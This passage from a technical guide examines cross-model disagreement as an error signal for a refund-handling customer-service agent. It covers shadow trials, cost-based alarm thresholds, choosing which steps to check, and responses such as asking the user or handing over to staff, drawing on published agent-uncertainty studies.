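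| 10 steps, with the wrong order opened at step 2 and agreement afterwards | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 | Step 2 | No |
| 10 steps, with a false carrier record that misleads both models | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | No |

A running sum gives the long, harmless search the highest score. Adding makes sense for some measures of uncertainty, such as entropy. Oh and colleagues show that the entropies of successive actions and observations, each given what came before, add up to the total entropy of the trajectory. Disagreement scores weighted by potential harm don't have this property, so 15 trivial differences shouldn't outweigh one disputed refund.

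Averaging removes the effect of length, but the task with different refund amounts would average 0.02 if it had 50 steps, lower than the harmless search. Oh and colleagues averaged token-probability measures and stated confidence over conversations about telephone support. The AUROC was 0.58 to 0.69, higher than most of the study's results on retail tasks but still weak.

The maximum preserves a single dangerous disagreement, but it can't fall when later evidence resolves that disagreement, so the confirmed refund looks as doubtful as the wrong one. Longer tasks are also more likely to produce at least one high score, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

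The first large disagreement is the step where the running maximum first crosses a threshold. It has the same faults as the maximum, but it also identifies a step to inspect. In the case of the wrong order, this is the only step where the models disagreed, before the mistaken record influenced both of them. The measure is misleading when agents explore different routes at the start, as Mehta's weak results for the second step suggest.

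Li and colleagues suggest that early signals are weak because agents often abandon one line of search and start another, which they call path switching. They looked for phrases such as "try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between stated confidence and final success was below 0.15 in the steps before the last switch, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. These later steps are also closer to the end of the run, which may explain part of the increase. Still, a disagreement about a search the agent later abandons probably reveals little about its final answer.

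They also compared six ways of summarising confidence over a run. At the end of a run, the last step's stated confidence was the best predictor. Halfway through, the lowest stated confidence so far did best, but it raised the average AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. For three of the four token-probability measures, the maximum was most often the best summary. The best summary therefore depends on the signal, and these results don't show which one suits cross-model disagreement.

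For the parcel agent, a list of unresolved serious disagreements seems more useful than a single total. The software would add a disagreement about a refund or an order number and remove it once new evidence settles it. The carrier's record can settle whether a parcel is lost, but not whether the agent opened the right order. If one model chose order 4417 and the other chose 4471, the software should remove that disagreement only after the customer's reply or another independent source settles it.

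The list would be empty for the false carrier record, so an empty list can't prove that a refund is safe. Ma and colleagues similarly advise against using high consistency across repeated runs of one model as the only basis for authorising consequential actions. The shop may want to confirm large refunds with the customer or a member of staff even when the two models have agreed at every step.

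## Testing the signal, setting a threshold and acting on a disagreement

Before letting disagreements stop an agent, an operator can test the signal in a shadow trial. The second model proposes an action at every step, but the agent carries out only the acting model's action. Nothing changes for customers, and existing safeguards, such as staff approval of large refunds, stay in place.

### Running the trial

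For each step, the software logs the saved context, both proposals, the fields that differ and the resulting score. It also logs the task, the step number, the cost and delay of each call, and the versions of both models, the prompts and the tools. To compare disagreement with cheaper signals, the software asks the acting model for its confidence and samples a second action from it. It makes these requests in separate calls and keeps their output out of the agent's history.

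People then label each proposal as right or wrong, without knowing which model made it or whether the two models agreed. If two different proposals are both right, the comparison rule was too strict. The definition of an error has to match the loss the operator wants to prevent. In Piatrashyn and colleagues' household game, the judging model labelled 856 of 2,411 steps as wrong, and it counted going round in circles as an error. That definition works when the task is to find a mug, but a shop worried about refunds needs a narrower one.

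Steps where the models agree need labels too, because they contain the errors that the comparison misses. Suppose the models disagree on 208 of 1,000 steps. The operator could label all 208 and a random 200 of the other 792. If 18 of those 200 are wrong, about 71 of the 792 probably are, with a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 109. If the acting model was wrong in 128 of the disagreements, the comparison caught about 64% of its errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 74%.

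Even that interval is too narrow if many steps come from the same tasks. Twenty steps about one parcel share a customer, a history and often a mistake. For tasks of m steps whose errors have correlation ρ within a task, the variance of an estimated error rate grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 steps per task and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so 1,000 steps hold about as much information as 345 independent ones. A simple remedy is to resample whole tasks instead of steps. The operator draws tasks at random with replacement, recomputes the result, repeats this a thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. The operator should also choose the threshold on one set of tasks and test it on another, keeping all steps from a task in the same set. *From Uncertainty to Action* grouped its data this way.

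A shadow trial has a bias that more data won't remove, because every history in it comes from the acting model alone. Once alarms change what the agent does, later steps look different. Piatrashyn and colleagues had this problem because they set their threshold on runs without the larger model, and the number of calls to that model then differed slightly from their target. They suggest updating the threshold during a warm-up period with the larger model switched on.

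### Baselines at equal cost

Disagreement has to outperform signals that need fewer tokens, or outperform them when both use the same number of tokens. *From Uncertainty to Action* reports how many extra tokens several signals need per step for an agent built on Gemma-4-31B that writes code to operate simulated apps.

| Signal | Extra tokens if the model rereads the context | Extra tokens if the context is cached |
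|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Probability the model gives to its action being right | 7,559 | 33 |
| Stated confidence | 7,604 | 75 |

The agent's own step took 7,529 tokens, nearly all of them context. Models can't share a cache, so a second model must read the whole context at least once, while a repeated sample from the acting model can reuse its cached context. One call to each of two models may therefore cost more than two samples from one, so the methods should be compared by money or tokens rather than by number of calls. Stated confidence costs little but isn't necessarily useful. Gemma, for example, gave a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps.

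Counting steps requires no extra computation, and Matsnev shows how easily the step count can be mistaken for a confidence signal. In ALFWorld, a household game, the product of GPT-5.1's stated confidences over a run predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. When Matsnev replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94, because each extra step makes the product smaller and long runs tend to fail. Dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. On simulated websites, neither the real nor the random product predicted success well. An operator can run the same check on disagreement by randomly shuffling the alarms among the steps of all tasks and checking whether the number of alarms per task still predicts failure.

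Using the better model for every step may be the hardest baseline to beat. Piatrashyn and colleagues' system, ReDAct, calls a large model when the small model's token probabilities indicate uncertainty. They used 100 attempts to set a threshold that would produce about five large-model calls per attempt, which came to about 15% of steps in ALFWorld.

| Who acts in ALFWorld | Tasks completed | Inference cost |
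|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 on random steps | 77.0% | $14 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 when perplexity is high | 80.8% | $16 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45 |

Matching GPT-5.2 at about a third of its cost is a good result, but calling GPT-5.2 at random gave 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained. The other 3.8 points could be chance in this pairing, although choosing calls by perplexity beat random calls in every pairing tested. In a second game, where an agent must find a key and open a door, Qwen3-80B with help from GPT-5.2 reached 95.0%, below the 99.0% GPT-5.2 reached alone.

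Comparing both models live at every step would have cost roughly $54, more than running GPT-5.2 alone. The extra cost is justified only if disagreement catches errors that GPT-5.2 would make itself. ReDAct can't show whether it would, because it accepts whatever the large model proposes.

ReDAct's calls to the large model in ALFWorld also came mostly late in an attempt. The small model became less certain as a failing attempt went on, so many of the calls came when the attempt was already going badly. The operator should check when alarms occur during the trial, because an alarm after the refund is of little use.

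### Setting the threshold from costs

Once the trial has measured how many errors the comparison catches and how many false alarms it raises, costs decide whether to act on it. Let c be the number of errors caught, f the number of false alarms, L the loss from one error and A the cost of handling one alarm. If handling always fixes the error, acting on disagreements pays when

cL > (c + f)A, or L/A > 1 + f/c.

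The first case below uses the correlated pair from the earlier thousand-step example. In the second, the acting model is wrong a tenth as often.

| Per 1,000 steps | Common errors | Rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Acting model's errors | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 128 | 13 |
| False alarms | 80 | 78 |
| Alarms for each error caught | 1.6 | 7 |
| Net saving if an error costs €40 and an alarm €5 | €4,080 | €65 |

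When errors are common, the comparison is worth acting on once an error costs 1.6 times as much as an interruption, but when they are rare, an error has to cost about 7 times as much. The required ratio rises even though the signal still catches 64% of errors and its false-alarm rate falls from 10% of good steps to 8%. If that rate had stayed at 10%, there would be 98 false alarms, the required ratio would be nearly 9, and the shop would lose €35 instead of saving €65.

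With the 10% rate, the AUROC is 0.77 in both cases. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so an operator can't tell from a published AUROC whether a signal is worth using. An operator who improves the acting model has to recalculate whether the signal is still worth using, because errors become less common.

The rule leaves out the cost of calling the second model on every step. At 7 cents a call, this would add €70 per 1,000 steps, which would eliminate the saving in the second case but make little difference in the first.

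#### When handling doesn't fix the error

Assuming that handling always works is optimistic. If it fixes only half of the caught errors, both ratios double, to about 3 and 14. Handling can also spoil a good step, for example when a needless question confuses the customer. If every caught error is fixed but 10% of false alarms turn a right action into a wrong one, the ratio rises only from 1.6 to 1.7 when errors are common. When errors are rare, it rises from 7 to 17.5, because the 78 false alarms create about 8 new errors, which offset more than half of the 13 fixed.

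*From Uncertainty to Action* provides evidence that this kind of harm is common. The researchers took 1,864 recorded runs, inserted one of four kinds of help at each step except the last, and let the agent continue from there, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings. When they intervened at a random step of a run that would have succeeded, every kind of help reduced task completion, by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen3.6-35B. An operator with a copy of the environment can run the same check by replaying some false alarms, applying the planned response and counting how many tasks now fail.

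#### Choosing a cut-off

For a graded score, the cost rule should hold for each group of alarms, not only for the total. Suppose that 60 of the 208 alarms in the first case are differences between searches, and only 4 of those 60 involve an error. At the shop's prices, handling the 60 alarms costs €300 and prevents at most €160 of losses. Handling all 208 alarms still saves a lot of money, but dropping this group would save at least €140 more. A given kind of disagreement is worth handling when the chance that it involves an error exceeds A/L, which is one in eight here.

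Some operators have a fixed review capacity, such as 30 cases a day, rather than a price per review. They can raise the threshold until the trial data produce that many alarms, much as Piatrashyn and colleagues did with their target of five calls. The monitor in *From Uncertainty to Action* instead sets the threshold so that the agent interrupts only a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. Removing this limit reduced the benefit in nine of twelve tests. Limiting false alarms this way is sensible when the operator can't put a price on an error, but it doesn't guarantee that the alarms will be worth their cost.

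### Which steps to give to a second model

If the second model is too expensive to run at every step, the operator has to choose when to run it, and researchers disagree about how to choose. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first sample the acting model several times. They accept its answer if the samples are very similar and reject it if they vary widely. They call the second model only when the similarity falls in the middle range, where self-consistency is least informative.

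They have good evidence for using a second model. To estimate the best performance any self-consistency method could reach, they trained a neural network on the similarities between one model's samples. Existing methods were already close to that ceiling. Adding a second model's answers raised it, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. They report that calling the second model only in the middle range kept detection performance high with much less computation, across three sets of questions and 20 pairs of models.

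Xue and colleagues accept the answers that the acting model gives most consistently, without consulting a second model. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this rule skips the cases where they found disagreement most useful.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose 1,000 refund decisions divide as follows, and the second model again catches 64% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of good steps.

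| Acting model's self-consistency | Steps | Errors | Errors the second model would catch | Calls per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 30 | 19 | 31 |
| Middle | 250 | 100 | 64 | 4 |
| Low | 150 | 70 | 45 | 3 |

A call in the middle range is eight times as likely to catch an error as one in the high range, which favours Xue and colleagues' approach if calls are the main cost. But every test based on the acting model alone would miss the 30 errors in the high range. At 1 cent per call, checking all 600 costs €6 and handling the 76 alarms costs €380, while the checks prevent €760 in wrong refunds, so the shop saves about €370. The saving would shrink if both models share confident errors more often, which is plausible and which the trial can measure.

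Xue and colleagues' rule may not save compute for agents, because it requires several samples from the acting model to determine whether to call the second. An agent that normally takes one sample per step would use more compute checking whether a step falls in the middle range than calling the second model once.

#### Irreversible actions first

Possible loss is a better basis than self-consistency for choosing which steps to send to a second model. The cost rule already implies this, since L is large for an action that nobody can undo. Choosing this way requires only a list of tools and their effects, with no sampling. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into three kinds: lookups, checks that only validate something, and commits that change the environment's state. In its 42 simulated environments, 176 of 541 tools, about a third, were commits. The share of steps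 that need a second model may be different, because agents may use some tools far more than others.

The same benchmark shows why the check has to come before the commit. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for instance because two records contradict each other. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so acting at random can't score above 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Each model attempted each task once. Language models wrote the tasks, although human reviewers judged 94 to 98% of a sample to be well designed.

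Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. One cancelled a customer's flight, then found that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and left the customer with no flight. A second model shown the task just before the cancellation might propose looking at the alternatives first. But many models fail these tasks, so it might also propose cancelling, and an operator can't rely on disagreement alone to prevent this mistake. A fixed rule that the agent must find a replacement flight before cancelling the old one would be cheaper and more reliable than a second model.

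The second model should run on commits, on the steps that select a customer or an order, and on a small random sample of other steps. The random sample keeps the estimates of missed errors up to date.

### Responding to a disagreement

What the agent should do about a disagreement depends on what could settle it.

| Response | When it fits | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sample both models again | The difference may be chance | Each model proposes an action twice more |
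| Look up a fact | A tool that changes nothing can settle it | Open the carrier's record |
| Ask the user | Only the user knows | Ask which of two orders is missing |
| Consult a third or stronger model | The step is hard and no tool can settle it | Interpret an unusual complaint |
| Let the models exchange reasons | They read the same facts differently | One counted weekends and the other didn't |
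| Hand over to a person | The loss is large or the rule is unclear | Approve a large refund |
| Refuse | The rules forbid the action, or nobody can settle the dispute in time | Explain that the agent can't issue the refund |

When the models disagree, the agent should usually look up the relevant fact before sampling again, because a lookup adds information, while more samples only show whether a model's answers vary. If one model proposes a refund three times and the other proposes checking the record three times, sampling again won't resolve the disagreement.

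The research on what to do after an alarm uses signals other than disagreement between two models. ReDAct uses token probabilities, Matsnev uses what the agent reports about itself, and *From Uncertainty to Action* uses 14 measures computed from the acting model's token probabilities. Their results are better evidence about how to respond to an alarm than about the signal that triggers it.

#### Asking the user

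Matsnev had agents report two numbers at every step, their confidence in the action and their doubt about the request. Doubt was 0 if the user had specified everything, 0.5 if one detail was open, and 1 if critical details were missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent had to ask a question. For the tests, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated shop, and an agent that asked a question received the full request.

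Separating the two kinds of doubt helped agents ask at the right time. On the household tasks, averaged over five models, F1 was 73% higher than with a single confidence number. F1 combines the share of incomplete requests the agent noticed with the share of its questions that were justified. GPT-5.1 noticed 48% of incomplete household requests, and 94% of its questions there were justified, but in the shop it noticed only 11%, and 27% of its questions were justified.

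The best threshold also differed between models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 on household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88, but at 0.75 GPT-5.1 identified only 4% of incomplete requests. An operator who changes models will probably need to set the threshold again.

Asking the agent for more confidence numbers may distract it from its task. Across all tests, the success rate was 28.6% with one confidence number, 27.8% when the agent also kept its past confidence in its history, and 27.0% when a second number was added as well. Matsnev attributes the last drop to the longer prompt, but with about 2,500 runs per method, a difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger on the simulated websites, where success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. A second model avoids this problem because it runs in a separate call. When the two models disagree, the software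 can ask each one which detail is missing. If both name the same detail, such as the order number, that is a good reason to ask the customer for it.

#### Asking a stronger model

A stronger model can be wrong too, and Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, includes this in the cost rule. Let b be the chance that the acting model is right, q the chance that the stronger model is right, and γ the cost of calling it. Letting the acting model continue costs (1 − b)L on average. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is therefore better when

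b < q − γ/L.

If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, a call costs 40 cents and a wrong refund costs €40, the threshold is 0.89. But q has to be the stronger model's accuracy on disputed steps, which are harder than average. The stronger second model in the earlier example was right on 90% of all steps but only about 70% of disputed ones. Following it on a disputed refund leaves an expected loss of about €12, whereas checking the carrier's record costs €5.

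Shaikh proves that the extra loss from using an estimated b depends on how well calibrated the estimate is, and argues that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for choosing models. The test on real models was small, with a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. It confirmed two of three predictions.

A third model of similar ability is less useful for choosing between two proposals. No judge can pick a correct proposal when both are wrong, as they are on 48 of the 208 disputed steps in the correlated thousand-step example.

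#### Letting the models exchange reasons

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had 30 pairs of small open models answer questions and then revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. When the models did this on every question, F1 fell by 3 to 8 points on four of five tests and rose by 4 on the fifth, which used college-level exam questions. Limiting the exchange to questions where the models disagreed removed most of the loss. The largest remaining drop was 2.2 points, and two tests improved by 3 to 5 points.

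The two models should exchange reasons only after the software has recorded both proposals, and only if the proposals differ, because agreement reached by persuasion is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

Elahi and colleagues also measured how much two models' agreement should raise confidence. They converted each calibrated confidence c to log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), and added the two values when the models agreed. Two models that are each 80% confident give a combined confidence of 94%. This sum treats the models as independent, so the researchers multiplied it by a discount w fitted on separate data. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. The median discount, 0.65, lowers the combined confidence in this example from 94% to 86%.

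That figure fits the earlier example well. If the correlated pair had only two possible actions, they would agree on 840 steps and be right on 720 of them, or 86%. The match is partly luck. The discount comes from models that had read each other's reasoning, so two models that never communicate may need a different one, which the operator can fit on the trial data.

When the models disagree, the method subtracts the log-odds and picks the answer with the higher confidence. This assumes that one of them is right, so it would overstate confidence on the 48 steps where both are wrong.

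#### Which help improves the outcome

*From Uncertainty to Action* directly compares four kinds of help. For each kind, the researchers trained a monitor to use the uncertainty measures to estimate when that help would improve the result. The table shows the gain for Gemma, in percentage points, with at most one intervention per run while the agent was working.

| Help | AppWorld (operating apps) | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (shopping) |
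|---|---|---|---|
| Advice based on notes about past failures | 4.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| A stronger model writes the next action | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment | 0.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| The agent reflects on its progress | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Advice from past failures did best in all three, ahead of the stronger model. It also carries over most clearly to a shop, which can collect its agent's past mistakes and show the relevant ones when an alarm occurs. A monitor that also chose the kind of help at each step did no better overall than one that always gave this advice.

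Some of the benefit comes just from trying again. When the monitor could review a finished ALFWorld run and restart it from any step, Gemma gained 10.7 points. Subtracting the effect of restarting from the same step without advice left 5.0 points. An operator testing a response to disagreement needs the same control. Otherwise, the operator may credit sampling again with fixing errors that would have disappeared anyway.

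A step-level alarm may come in time to block a bad action but too late to correct the agent's course. In recoverable runs, the first wrong step, as judged afterwards, tended to come in the last third, while help worked best in the middle. If the models disagree just before a refund, for example, the system can still block it, but it may be too late to get the conversation back on track.

#### Handing over or refusing

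A person reviewing a disputed step should see both proposals and the evidence for each, in random order and without being told which one would go ahead. Otherwise the easiest response is to approve the acting model's choice. If no one is available, the agent should state clearly that it has not acted. *AgentAbstain* counts an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as correct, but it does not count stopping silently halfway through, which leaves the user to find out what happened.

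### Signs that the signal is failing

If the acting model still makes errors, near-total agreement is a sign that the comparison is missing them. Each disagreement can reveal at most one of the acting model's errors, so if audits show that it is wrong on 20% of steps and the two models agree on 98%, the comparison catches at most a tenth of the errors. The models may agree this often because they share a base model or because the second model sees the acting model's reasoning. Audits of agreed steps have to continue after the trial to detect the missed errors, and the samples need to be large enough, because sixty agreed refunds without an error are still consistent with an error rate of about 5%.

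The signal can also raise too many alarms about harmless differences, such as two wordings of a question or two searches in a different order. This is probably happening if staff approve the acting model's action in nearly every case, though they may also have stopped reading the cases. The operator can check by mixing in a few old cases where the acting model was wrong and seeing whether staff catch them. If the differences are harmless, the comparison rule needs changing, because raising the threshold would also hide some real errors.

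A sudden change in the alarm rate often has a technical cause. A new tool description may cause the second model to make mistakes, or a formatting fault may turn its proposals into invalid calls. Counting missing proposals makes such faults easy to spot.

The effects of a model update are harder to notice, because a new version can change which errors the two models share without changing the alarm rate. The operator should keep a few hundred labelled steps from the trial, run both models on them after every change to a model, a prompt or a tool, and give more weight to the number of errors caught than to the number of alarms.
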